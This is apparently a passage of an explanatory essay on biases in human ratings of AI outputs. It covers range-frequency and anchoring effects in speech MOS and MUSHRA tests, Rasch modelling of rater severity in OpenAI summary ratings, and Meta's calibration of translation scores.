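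The predicted fall of 1.7 points is larger than the biggest fall in the speech tests, 1.28. Parducci also lists ten comparisons from published experiments in which people rated the same middling item in two differently skewed sets. The item's rating shifted by 0.11 to 0.42 of the scale's length, or about 0.4 to 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A fall of 1.7 is therefore possible, but at the upper end of that range.

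The theory also predicts that the worst item in a batch always gets the lowest rating, but the worst speech system didn't. If its original score had been 4, its final score would have been about 2.7. One likely reason is that a system's clips vary in quality, so not all of them can be the worst in the test. Another is that people have heard speech all their lives and probably compare a clip with more than just the other clips in the session.

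The same confusion gets into training data when developers pool ratings from separate tests. If they trained a model to predict quality from both batches in the example, the training data would label the same clip both 4.0 and 2.3. Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, concludes that researchers can't combine MOS datasets from separate tests for this reason. She reports that range-equalizing bias has less effect on models trained on preferences between clips. One team derived such preferences from pairs of ratings by the same listener, but they contain no absolute standard.

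### Do listeners keep an absolute standard?

Even in the 11-system test, ratings stayed skewed towards the top of the scale. Cooper and Yamagishi take this as a sign that listeners kept some sense of absolute quality while they stretched the scale. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because range-frequency theory predicts the same skew from listeners who have no absolute standard at all. In the theory, the average judgment is

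average J = 0.5 + w × (average quality − midpoint of the range)/range.

The average rating is therefore above the middle of the scale whenever the average quality is above the midpoint between the worst and best items. Five of the top 11 systems were recordings of natural speech, so the batch may well have had many excellent clips and a smaller number of weaker ones.

Parducci tested this prediction by letting people win small sums of money and asking them to rate how satisfying each win was on a scale from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly towards the top of that range, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly towards the bottom. Wins averaged 14 cents in both groups. The first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second group's 3.4, close to the predicted 4.5 and 3.5. The theory also predicts that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins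 would lower its average rating to 4.0. In the same way, adding a few superb outputs to a batch could lower its average rating even though it raises the average quality.

Google's internal tests give better evidence that listeners bring a standard with them. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated 113 listening tests, some asking for MOS ratings and others for direct preferences between two systems. In the MOS tests, listeners heard only one system and rated how natural it sounded from 1 to 5, in half-point steps. For pairs of systems that had spoken the same sentences in separate tests, the gap between the two scores was largely repeatable, with a correlation of 0.84 between the original and repeated gaps. If listeners had judged each clip only against the others in the session, good and bad systems would have received similar averages, provided the quality of their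 clips varied in a similar way.

The scores themselves were also stable. The average change between the original and repeated MOS tests was 0.015 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the typical test moved up or down by 0.068 points. Absolute scores can therefore hold for about a year if the setup doesn't change. This shows that the procedure gives consistent scores, but not that the scores are right.

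A developer who compares a MOS with a cut score also needs a realistic margin of error. Camp and colleagues found that the real differences between repeated MOS tests are about three times as large as the usual formula predicts. The formula assumes that ratings are independent, but each listener rates many clips. The observed differences imply a standard error of around 0.06, so a system with a MOS of 4.05 is less than one standard error above a cut of 4.

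Scores are much less stable when the comparison set changes over the years. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a retest of three systems from a 2013 speech synthesis competition, this time alongside four modern ones. The older systems kept their order but lost a full point each. Cooper and Yamagishi also note that Tacotron 2, a speech system from Google, had a MOS of 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The studies used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system, so the decline has several possible causes, including listeners' standards rising as they get used to better speech. But we would also expect a decline if researchers had gradually stopped comparing Tacotron 2 with bad systems.

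In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 187-system ratings and found that men scored clips higher than women did. The gap was 0.167 points for clips with an average score between 1 and 2, but only 0.030 for clips between 4 and 5, so subtracting the same number from every man's ratings would overcorrect the best clips or undercorrect the worst. For a cut score near 4, this gap is much smaller than a context effect of a whole point.

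### The number of categories

Replacing a seven-point scale with "reject", "borderline" and "accept" would give people less scale to stretch, but psychological experiments suggest that having fewer categories makes one kind of context effect worse. Parducci and Wedell (1986), in *The Category Effect with Rating Scales*, found that a skewed set of items shifts ratings more when people have three categories than when they have nine.

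Under the theory, an output's rank in its batch affects its rating more when there are few categories. If a rater tries to use three categories about equally often, roughly a third of any batch ends up in "reject", even if every output is acceptable. One well-placed category boundary is enough for a cut score, but only if it stays in the same place from batch to batch.

Adding categories solves only part of the problem, because a change of range also moves ratings. Suppose a finer scale raises w from 0.5 to 0.75. In the speech example, the fall due to rank shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5 points, but the fall due to range grows from 0.7 to 1.05, so the total only shrinks from 1.7 to 1.55. A slider also doesn't guarantee that raters will use more categories, as the WMT scores showed.

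### The pull of the first example

Range and frequency effects depend on which outputs are in the batch, and the theory predicts the same ratings in any order, but anchoring depends on what the rater saw first. The effects can also oppose each other, since an excellent output anywhere in the batch tends to make the others look worse, whereas an excellent first output may pull later ratings up towards its own.

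Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, looked for anchoring in more than 300,000 ratings of web pages for Microsoft's Bing search engine. Almost 600 trained judges had labeled the pages on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", in a largely random order. When the first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". When the first label was "bad", later ones were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the effect disappeared after about ten pages.

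Longer runs of similar items can have the opposite effect. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that controlled the quality of the first 20 documents. Judges who began with good documents rated the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than judges who began with bad ones. Thomas and colleagues count this as anchoring too, but it looks more like a range or frequency effect, because 20 documents are enough to give a judge a comparison set.

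Not every study finds anchoring. *One Shot Crowdtesting* (Seufert and Hoßfeld, 2016) had online workers rate five short videos each and found no significant difference between those who started with the worst quality and those who started with the best. But the main comparisons had little more than 15 ratings per group. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for each average would be about half a point, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

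Anchoring is easier to deal with than the range and frequency effects. A developer can discard the first ten ratings of each session, or show outputs in a different random order to each rater so that no output always follows a good or bad start. Neither step changes which outputs are in the batch, so those effects remain. Seufert and Hoßfeld examined a more drastic design in which each person rates only one output. This removes the comparison set from the session, but it takes many more people, and a developer can't tell from a single rating whether the rater is severe or lenient.

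### Fixed reference samples at both ends

Another remedy is to include the same very good and very bad samples in every test to keep the ends of the scale fixed. The ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes a widely used version called MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". Listeners hear several versions of one recording and rate each from 0 to 100. One version is a hidden copy of the original, and at least one is deliberately poor. Audio engineers call the poor versions anchors, but "low reference sample" is a less confusing name here because their purpose is to steady the scale.

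The reference samples fix the ends of the scale. In a MUSHRA test of speech enhancement systems in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026), the hidden original averaged 99.9 and the low reference sample averaged 1.6. But a cut score usually lies between the ends, where scores still change with the comparison set.

Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, showed this with one jazz-rock recording that he muffled to different degrees by removing high frequencies. He made two sets of 11 versions, one mostly good and the other mostly bad. Both sets included the original recording and the same low and middle reference samples. The middle sample kept only frequencies below 7 kHz. Each of 120 listeners rated one set, and he kept the data from 99 of them after checking their reliability. The middle sample scored 27.3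 points higher in the mostly bad set than in the mostly good one.

Range-frequency theory comes very close to this figure. The best and worst versions were the same in both sets, so the middle sample kept its position in the range, but its rank changed. Of the ten other versions, two were worse than it in the good set and seven in the bad set, which raises F from 0.2 to 0.7. With w at 0.5, the predicted shift is 25 points out of 100.

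The sample whose score shifted was one of MUSHRA's own fixed points. The scale has five evenly spaced labels from "bad" to "excellent", and the 27-point shift is larger than the gap between neighboring labels. Earlier experiments with experienced listeners found smaller shifts of 17 and 22 points, which suggests that experience may reduce the shift but doesn't eliminate it. Zieliński also tried showing one slider at a time instead of several together, in case listeners were spacing the sliders out by eye, but this didn't reduce the shift.

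Labels don't stop scores in the middle of the scale from shifting either. Balyka and Zielinski (2025), in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, had more than 120 inexperienced listeners rate two sets of recordings with highly skewed quality, on scales with and without labels. The skew distorted the scale more than the labels did. In a separate review of listening-test biases, Zielinski advises researchers not to draw conclusions about quality by matching scores to labels at fixed positions, which is what a developer does by setting the cut at the start of "good".

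The name given to a reference sample can affect its score. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of an open collection of audio ratings, one group of listeners scored muffled recordings much lower when those recordings served as reference samples than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. The study attributes this to training that had mentioned "anchors". The surrounding recordings also differed, so the wording may not be the only cause, but it seems wise not to tell raters which outputs are deliberately bad.

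The choice of low sample also affects the other scores. According to *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener Influenced by Anchors*, when that sample's quality changes, listeners shift their use of the scale by up to 60% of the change. Lechler, Moradi and Balić (2025) report in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* that ratings are more consistent when the low sample has the same kinds of flaws as the systems in the test.

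### Rating one system at a time

If the other systems in a test affect the scores, a developer can leave them out and keep only the reference samples. Lechler and Balić (2025) tested this in *MUSHRA-1S* on codecs, which compress speech for transmission. Listeners rated one codec at a time, alongside a fixed original and a fixed low-quality sample.

Range-frequency theory suggests that this design should give steadier scores. If the three samples are the listener's whole comparison set, and the codec's quality lies between the other two, the codec always ranks in the middle, so F stays at 0.5 and J becomes 0.5R + 0.25. A codec 80% of the way from the low sample to the original then gets 65 out of 100, whatever other codecs the developer tests. The score is closer to the middle than it should be, but a developer can set the cut to allow for this. Listeners may still remember earlier recordings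 from the session, so the context is unlikely to be perfectly constant.

In one experiment with four codecs of medium to high quality, the scores differed from those of a standard MUSHRA test by at most 0.53 points out of 100. In another, with three versions of an older codec, the largest difference was 3.38 points. Lechler and Balić had rescaled the results so that the scores for the two reference samples matched across tests, which guarantees agreement at those two points but not between them. They also collected ordinary five-point ratings. These couldn't separate any of four high-quality codecs from the next best, because the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. A five-point scale may therefore be of little help to a developer with a high standard, even when the comparison set is fixed.

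The scores still depended on the low sample. When Lechler and Balić replaced it with a better one, the scores of the high-quality codecs fell. Stablecodec scored below a codec called ESC with the original low sample but above it with the better one, as it had in the standard test. Lechler and Balić couldn't fully explain the reversal. A cut score from such a test is valid only for the reference samples used to set it, so a developer who replaces either sample has to set the cut again.

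## Summary ratings: modelling how each rater uses the scale

Fixed reference samples keep the context of a test consistent, but two people who hear the same samples can still use the scale differently. WMT's z-scores adjust for each rater's mean and standard deviation, but not for the shape of the rater's score distribution. Psychometricians, who study measurement in tests and surveys, estimate the quality at which each rater switches from one rating to the next. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this approach to a set of ratings from OpenAI.

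The ratings come from early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which OpenAI trained models to write summaries that people preferred. To see how well this had worked, 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

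Most of the 15 raters rarely used the low end of the scale and tended to give 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that the summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart. Raters 4, 10 and 12 didn't show this pattern. Since most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, a worse mix of systems probably doesn't explain the difference.

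### Why agreement can look high and low at once

The dataset has 6,312 ratings, and 371 summaries have ratings from at least two people. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.50. On the other dimensions, kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.48 for coverage.

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

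κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But one said yes to 58 dogs and the other to 53, so they would have agreed on about 86% even if each had assigned the same number of yeses at random. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858)/(1 − 0.858), or 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the data so that yes and no were about equally common but the specialists still agreed on 53 dogs, kappa rose to 0.77.

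Kappa can be negative even when raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract legal reasoning from court judgments, reports 78.6% exact agreement on the form of the summaries. Ratings of the same summary never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

With more than two categories, researchers often use a version of kappa that counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

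weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two ratings of the same summary) / (average squared difference between ratings paired at random).

If nearly every rating is a 7, ratings paired at random are also close together. This makes kappa's denominator small, so a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low. Coverage and overall quality had much lower exact agreement than accuracy but almost the same kappa. That fits this explanation if their ratings were more spread out than the accuracy ratings.

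The skewed ratings only partly explain the low kappas, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call an artifact of the skew. On accuracy, 8.9% of pairs differed by one point and 22.6% by more, with an average difference of 0.74 points. If that average ignores the direction of the difference, the pairs that differed by more than one point must have been almost three points apart on average, and the average squared difference across all pairs is at least 2. If the raters had spread their scores evenly from 1 to 7, disagreements of that size would have given a kappa of up to about 0.75, so the skew does lower kappa. But three-point disagreements still matter. Under OpenAI's rubric, a 7 means that a summary has no incorrect statements, and a 4 means that it has at least one substantial unsupported or contradictory statement. When one rater gives a 7 and another a 4, one of them has probably missed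 an error or seen one that isn't there.

Statisticians disagree about how to read a low kappa in such data. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) reports that Gwet rejects kappa's estimate of chance agreement because it treats every rating as if the rater had chosen it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the subjects are very alike, which is the problem of range restriction again. For a developer with a cut score, agreement on failures alone is more useful. The eye specialists gave nine "no" verdicts between them, and only one dog got a "no" from both. That dog accounts for two of the nine verdicts, so agreement on "no" was 22%, compared with 94% on "yes".

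### Building the model one term at a time

The many-facet Rasch model describes how likely a rater is to give each rating. It is easiest to start with a rater who can only pass or fail a summary. Let θ be the summary's latent quality and b the rater's category boundary. The basic Rasch model is

log(probability of a pass / probability of a fail) = θ − b.

A pass and a fail are equally likely at θ = b. The unit of θ is the logit, and each logit above the boundary multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.72. A summary one logit above the boundary passes 73% of the time.

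The model also allows for differences between raters. A severe rater requires higher quality before passing a summary, so the boundary moves up by that rater's severity, ρ. Some dimensions are also harder to score well on, which moves the boundary up by the dimension's difficulty, δ. The right-hand side becomes θ − δ − ρ. Psychometricians call each source of variation a facet, which gives the model its name.

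A seven-point scale has six boundaries, and the model applies the same rule to each pair of neighbouring categories. For rater j, dimension i and the step from rating k − 1 to rating k, it is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ.

The last term, τⱼₖ, is the position of that boundary relative to the centre of the rater's boundaries. If a rater's τ values average zero, ρ gives the location of the whole set of boundaries and the τ values give their spacing. Many applications use one set of τ values for all raters, so raters can differ only in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater a separate set.

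To turn these log-odds into probabilities, we give the lowest rating a weight of 1. The weight of each higher rating is the weight of the one below it multiplied by e^(θ − boundary). Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of that rating.

### Wide boundaries, narrow ratings

If a summary has a latent quality of 0 and a rater's boundaries on a three-point scale are at −1 and +1, the weights for the three ratings are 1, 2.72 and 1, so the middle rating has a probability of 2.72/4.72, or 58%. If the boundaries are at −3 and +3, the weights are 1, 20.1 and 1, and that probability rises to 91%.

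| Rater's boundaries | Latent quality | Rating of 1 | Rating of 2 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| −3 and +3 | 0 | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| −1 and +1 | 2 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| −3 and +3 | 2 | 0.5% | 73% | 27% |

Widely spaced boundaries therefore indicate centrality. If a developer accepts only summaries rated 3, a summary with a quality of 2 will usually pass if the first rater scores it and usually fail if the second does, even though both raters have a severity of zero.

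Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give conflicting descriptions of how a central rater's boundaries are spaced. They first write that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have boundaries close together, and then that a large standard deviation among a rater's boundaries indicates centrality. The second statement is correct because, as Eckes and Jin (2021) explain in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, a central rater puts a wide range of quality into the middle categories, so the lower boundaries must drop and the upper ones must rise.

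The same two quantities describe a rater who compresses scores into the top of the scale. Rater B in the opening example, who gives only 5s, 6s and 7s, has boundaries three times as far apart as rater A's, and the centre of B's full set of boundaries is 100 quality points lower. Wide spacing narrows the range of scores a rater gives, and severity determines where on the scale that range falls. With real ratings, though, we could locate only B's boundaries at 25 and 75. B never gives a 4 or less, so B's scores show only that the lower boundaries are below the quality of everything in the batch. This matters only if the cut score falls among those lower boundaries.

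Estimating separate boundaries for every rater takes a lot of data. With seven categories, there are six numbers to estimate per rater: a severity and five freely varying τ values. Eckes and Jin used a simpler model, in which all raters share the same τ values but each rater multiplies them by a personal centrality weight, ω. If the shared values are −1 and +1, a rater with ω = 3 has boundaries at −3 and +3, as in the table. This leaves only two numbers to estimate per rater, severity and ω.

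In two studies of German writing tests, Eckes and Jin found that severity and centrality were moderately correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other, so severity alone wouldn't have identified the central raters. Centrality also changed examinees' rank order. They cite simulations by Jin and Wang in which leaving centrality out of the model biased the estimates when raters differed in it, while including it when they didn't did little harm. This is a good reason to include centrality whenever scale compression is a concern.

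### One severe rater, or fourteen lenient ones?

Most of OpenAI's raters had a severity near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had very widely spaced boundaries for many of the systems, which is a sign of centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out this rater for closer examination.

The estimates for individual raters are rough. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each system's summaries separately, and the 6,312 ratings from 15 raters on 19 systems gave them an average of about 22 ratings per rater for each system. Most raters gave few low scores, so the lower boundaries are estimated from very little data, and they warn that many of the centrality estimates may be noisy. Each rater's severity and centrality also varied between systems. Some of this is probably noise, but raters may also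 have been harsher on some systems than on others.

This model measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters. If rater 10 followed the rubric carefully while everyone else gave 7s out of habit, the model would still classify rater 10 as severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest that a project might flag the 2.5% of raters at each end of each measure for review. This rule finds unusual raters, and retraining them would make the panel more uniform, but it could also remove the one person applying the intended standard.

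### Nineteen models, nineteen zeros

The many-facet adjustment changed the ranking of the systems considerably. By raw averages, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human-written news summaries, was the best language model. A 6.7-billion-parameter model with similar training came second, and a model of the same size trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, the third-place model and a much smaller one, also trained with human feedback, ranked above every other system and the human writers. Models with no training in summarization were near the bottom in both rankings.

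Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems because some systems had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale. They note that the larger of the two winning models was scored by severe raters, including rater 10, who also kept to the middle. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, and when the same people score every system, their severity largely cancels out, so it is hard to see how differences in severity could have distorted the raw ranking so much.

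A more likely problem is that the rating model was fitted separately to each system. The ratings depend only on differences such as θ − ρ, so every fit needs a rule that sets the zero. Suppose two systems write equally good summaries, with a latent quality of 1, but the first system's raters have an average severity of 0 and the second's have an average of 0.5. If each fit sets its own raters' average severity to zero, the first system gets an estimate of 1 and the second gets 0.5. Separate fits can correct for differences among the raters of one system, but not for one system's whole panel being harsher. The fits probably didn't set average quality to zero instead, because all 19 systems would then tie except for noise, and the untrained models stayed near the bottom.

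Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't report which rule they used or any step that links the 19 scales. Without such a link, the scores aren't on a common scale, so the new ranking isn't good evidence that the human-feedback models were best. Applying a single latent cut score to all 19 systems would also be unsafe, because a θ of 1 could mean a different level of quality for each system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the analysis as a proof of concept.

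They tried to add the system as another facet, but the model couldn't be estimated. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, from the manual for Facets, a widely used program for fitting these models, describes a problem that may explain why. A student called John is also coded as male, and the program can't separate the effect of being John from the effect of being male on his score. Each summary likewise belongs to exactly one system, so the model can't divide its quality between the summary and the system. The manual's solution is to leave out the group, estimate everyone's ability together, and average by group afterwards. For OpenAI's data, that would mean fitting one model to all the summaries and then averaging the estimates for each system. Each rater would still need to be about equally severe with every system.

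Some comparisons between separate fits are legitimate, such as correlations, which don't depend on where each scale has its zero. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by language models. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37.

### Why raters must overlap

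A single model for all the data solves the problem only if the raters are connected. Suppose raters A and B score one set of summaries, raters C and D score another, and the second set gets lower scores. Its summaries may be worse, or C and D may be more severe. If we add one logit to the quality of every summary in the second set and one to the severity of both its raters, every predicted rating stays the same. According to Winsteps, the fit statistics don't change either, so a model can fit the data well even when the comparison between the groups is undetermined.

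One shared summary can connect the two groups, and the links can be indirect. If A and B have both scored some summaries, and B and C have both scored others, the model can compare A with C. One person who scores a couple of summaries from every colleague's batch can link a whole panel. However, any error in that person's scores affects the comparisons between all the others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five ratings per output, but more ratings don't help if groups of raters never score the same material.

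They consider OpenAI's data sufficiently linked, partly because different raters scored summaries of the same article. But the model has no term for the article, so scoring different summaries of it doesn't link two raters. The 371 summaries scored by more than one rater provide stronger links. With a separate model for each of the 19 systems, each model has about 20 of these summaries, and connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 links between pairs. A joint model could use all 371.

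If the ratings have already been collected and the groups don't overlap, the developer has to add an assumption, and the Winsteps documentation lists several. If raters received their summaries at random, the developer can assume that each group's batch has the same average quality. Alternatively, experts can choose one output of the same standard from each group and fix those outputs at the same value. Random assignment supports a fair comparison between raters, but only the experts' choice also provides outputs whose standard is known. It is usually easier to have the groups rate some of the same summaries from the start.

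### When categories are out of order

Fitting the boundaries can also show that a rating scale has more categories than raters use. Reversing the boundaries in the three-category example puts the step from 1 to 2 at +1 and the step from 2 to 3 at −1. At a latent quality of 0, the weights are then 1, 0.37 and 1, and the middle rating has a probability of 16%. The middle rating is never the most likely one at any level of quality, and as quality rises, raters mostly go straight from 1 to 3.

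*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found this pattern when nine language models rated 5,990 social media comments for hate speech. The models answered ten questions about each comment, most of them with five possible responses. For the questions on whether a comment dehumanizes a group, calls for violence against it or calls for mass killing, the boundaries between responses had no consistent order. Yet on a smaller set of 70 comments, the models' answers to the violence question had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, which indicates substantial agreement. Raters can agree that a comment clearly calls for violence, or clearly doesn't, without using the responses in between consistently.

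These raters were language models, but the corpus's creators found that human raters also used the five responses to the mass-killing question poorly, and reduced them to two. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the scale, adds that raters don't need to agree. If two raters differ greatly in severity, we should expect them to give the same comment different ratings.

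When boundaries are disordered, some choices of cut score make almost no difference, although in this model the average rating still rises with latent quality. With boundaries at −1 and +1 in the right order, an output has an even chance of a 2 or better at a quality of about −1.1, and of a 3 at about +1.1. With the boundaries reversed, those levels are only −0.2 and +0.2, so a developer who raised the cut from 2 to 3 expecting a much stricter standard would get nearly the same one. Merging the unused category with a neighbour loses little, as long as the developer doesn't need a cut between them.

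### Attaching the model to a standard

Even when raters are connected and categories are well ordered, a developer needs information from outside the model to set a cut score for acceptable outputs. Adding one logit to the quality of every summary and to the severity of every rater changes nothing observable, so analysts have to choose where to put zero. They often set it at the average rater's severity, in which case a quality of 0 only means that an average rater would place the summary around the middle of the scale.

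One source is a set of calibration items. Suppose summaries that just meet the standard have a latent quality of 2. The rater with boundaries at −1 and +1 would give them an average rating of 2.7, and the rater with boundaries at −3 and +3 would give them an average of 2.3. These averages are the two raters' own cut scores for averaged ratings, like the separate cuts for A and B in the opening example. The developer can also skip the conversion to ratings and compare each output's estimated quality with 2.

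Individual estimates can still be very uncertain. In the human ratings that Cong and colleagues analysed, the typical gap between a rating and the model's prediction was 0.89 points on a scale of 1 to 5 (the root mean square), even after adjusting for severity. Some of that gap arises because some summaries were good on one dimension and bad on another, but the rest is inconsistency that adjusting for severity can't remove. When a summary's only rater gives it a 7 on every dimension, the ratings put no upper limit on its quality, and any finite estimate depends on assumptions about summaries in general. If that rater is lenient enough to give 7s to mediocre work, the model can't separate mediocre summaries from excellent ones that got the same ratings.

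A rubric can also supply the standard. OpenAI's instructions for factual accuracy capped the score at 5 if a summary said anything that the article didn't mention, so a developer who wants no unsupported statements could put the standard at the boundary between 5 and 6. The rubric for overall quality is less helpful because it describes a 4 as "an okay representation of the post" that someone could significantly improve, and a 7 as excellent, but doesn't describe a 5 or a 6. In both cases the 15 raters would place the boundary at 15 different levels, and averaging them gives the panel's own interpretation of the rubric, which may be lenient.

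The developer must also decide whether one latent quality can represent everything the standard requires. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish combined all four dimensions and found that scores on them were fairly consistent with one another. But a Rasch model gives two summaries the same quality estimate if the same rater gives them the same total score. A summary with a 4 for accuracy, meaning it contains a substantial falsehood or unsupported claim, and 7s for everything else totals 25. So does a summary with a 7 for accuracy, meaning it has no factual errors, and 6s for everything else. A developer who won't accept false statements therefore needs a separate cut for accuracy.

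## Translation launches: correcting raters with a shared calibration set

Calibration items can supply the standard that ratings lack, but only if every rater can judge them. This is hard in translation, because the people who score Hindi output usually can't read Bosnian. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, faced this problem at Meta, where they wanted to know whether translation for a given language was good enough to launch. Each language had its own panel of professional translators, so Hindi could score higher than Bulgarian just because its panel was more lenient. Licht and colleagues wrote a rating scale with worked examples at every point and had all the panels score the same calibration items in English, the language they shared.

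### A scale with examples at every point

The scale, XSTS, measures how closely two sentences match in meaning and gives little weight to fluency. Raters see an original sentence and its translation without being told which is which.

| Score | Meaning | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than half of the main content matches | A woman plays the violin / a young lady enjoys listening to the guitar |
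| 2 | Some details match, but an important difference changes the meaning | James voted for Biden / Biden voted for James |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, with only unimportant details different | Sailors set out on a rainy Tuesday morning / on a Tuesday morning |
| 4 | Paraphrases that differ only in things like tone or formality | "the so-called human rights country" / "the country of alleged human rights" |
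| 5 | Equivalent in both meaning and style | "What's up yu'all?" / "Howdy guys!" |

A developer who wants translations that don't mislead anyone could set the cutoff for a single sentence at 3, the lowest score at which the important meaning survives. Licht and colleagues also set a high bar for a 4, so that good translations could receive different scores. Scores still clustered at the top, with the Hindi panel giving translations into English an average of 4.94.

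Three raters per language scored translations of 250 social media posts on XSTS and on a plain five-point quality scale. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), averaged 0.55 for XSTS and 0.43 for the plain scale. The comparison somewhat favours XSTS because the test used a four-point version of XSTS that merged 4 and 5, so raters couldn't disagree about the top two scores. Licht and colleagues say a later study with all five points confirmed the result.

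The results also varied a lot across the 12 translation directions, and XSTS had the higher kappa in only 7 of them. Its kappa for English–Indonesian was 0.99, which is suspiciously high for three people working independently. Without that direction, the average kappas would be 0.51 and 0.44.

Launch decisions are about whole systems, so they are based on average scores, but an average of 4.0 can hide many failures. A system could average 4.0 by always getting a 4, or by getting a 5 three quarters of the time and a 1 otherwise. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, reports that some languages had good scores for nearly every sentence, while others could have a high average despite many poor sentences.

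### One set of English sentences for every panel

The calibration set has 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair contains a machine translation and a human translation of the same text. Licht and colleagues chose pairs whose scores several raters had agreed on in earlier evaluations. They took 200 pairs at each score from 1 to 5, so the average agreed score is 3.0.

Every panel scores this set as well as about 1,000 machine translations in each direction for its own language. For each calibration item, Licht and colleagues take the median of the panel's ratings, then average the medians over the set. The correction is

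f(x) = x + a, where a = agreed average − panel's average.

Here a is the amount added to a panel's scores to correct them, not a property of the rater as it was earlier. If a panel averages 3.2 on the calibration set and the correct average is 3.0, the panel is too lenient by 0.2, so a is −0.2 and all of its scores fall by 0.2. Unlike z-scores, the corrected scores are tied to a standard outside the panel.

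Corrected scores are relative to the judgment of earlier raters, so if those raters were too lenient, every corrected score will be too lenient as well. Pairs on which several people agreed are also likely to be the clear cases, so the calibration set may not reveal a panel that is lenient only on borderline pairs.

Licht and colleagues also tried a version with a slope, f(x) = bx + a. Its second fixed point is the average score for professional human translations, which was 4.687 across all languages. If a panel averages c on the calibration set and h on the human translations, then

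b = (4.687 − 3) / (h − c) and a = 3 − bc.

The published scores imply that, for translations into English, the Slovenian panel's c was about 3.41 and its h about 5.00. That gives a slope of 1.06 and an a of about −0.63, so the system's raw score of 4.88 becomes 4.56. This version assumes that the human translations are equally good in every language. The WMT scores for Maasai give some reason to doubt that. Licht and colleagues preferred the shift, partly because a panel's severity towards excellent translations is a poor guide to how it scores mediocre ones.

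### Keeping scores on the scale

Corrected scores can fall outside the scale. If a system averages 4.8 and its panel averaged 2.7 on the calibration set, the correction a is +0.3 and the corrected score is 5.1, above the maximum of 5. The version with a slope gave translation from Georgian a score of 0.90, below the minimum of 1.

Licht and colleagues therefore proposed a moderated correction:

f(x) = x + tanh(a) × tanh(5 − x) if a is positive,

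f(x) = x + tanh(a) × tanh(x − 1) if a is negative.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, stays close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. In the example, tanh(0.3) is 0.291 and tanh(0.2) is 0.197. Their product is 0.057, so 4.8 becomes about 4.86. The corrected score can't pass 5, because tanh(5 − x) is never larger than the distance left to 5.

The first factor also shrinks large shifts. Licht and colleagues found that shifts of more than 0.5 tended to overcorrect. In their internal experiments, capping the shift at a value between 0.5 and 1.0 improved the match with automatic scores, but lower caps reduced this benefit.

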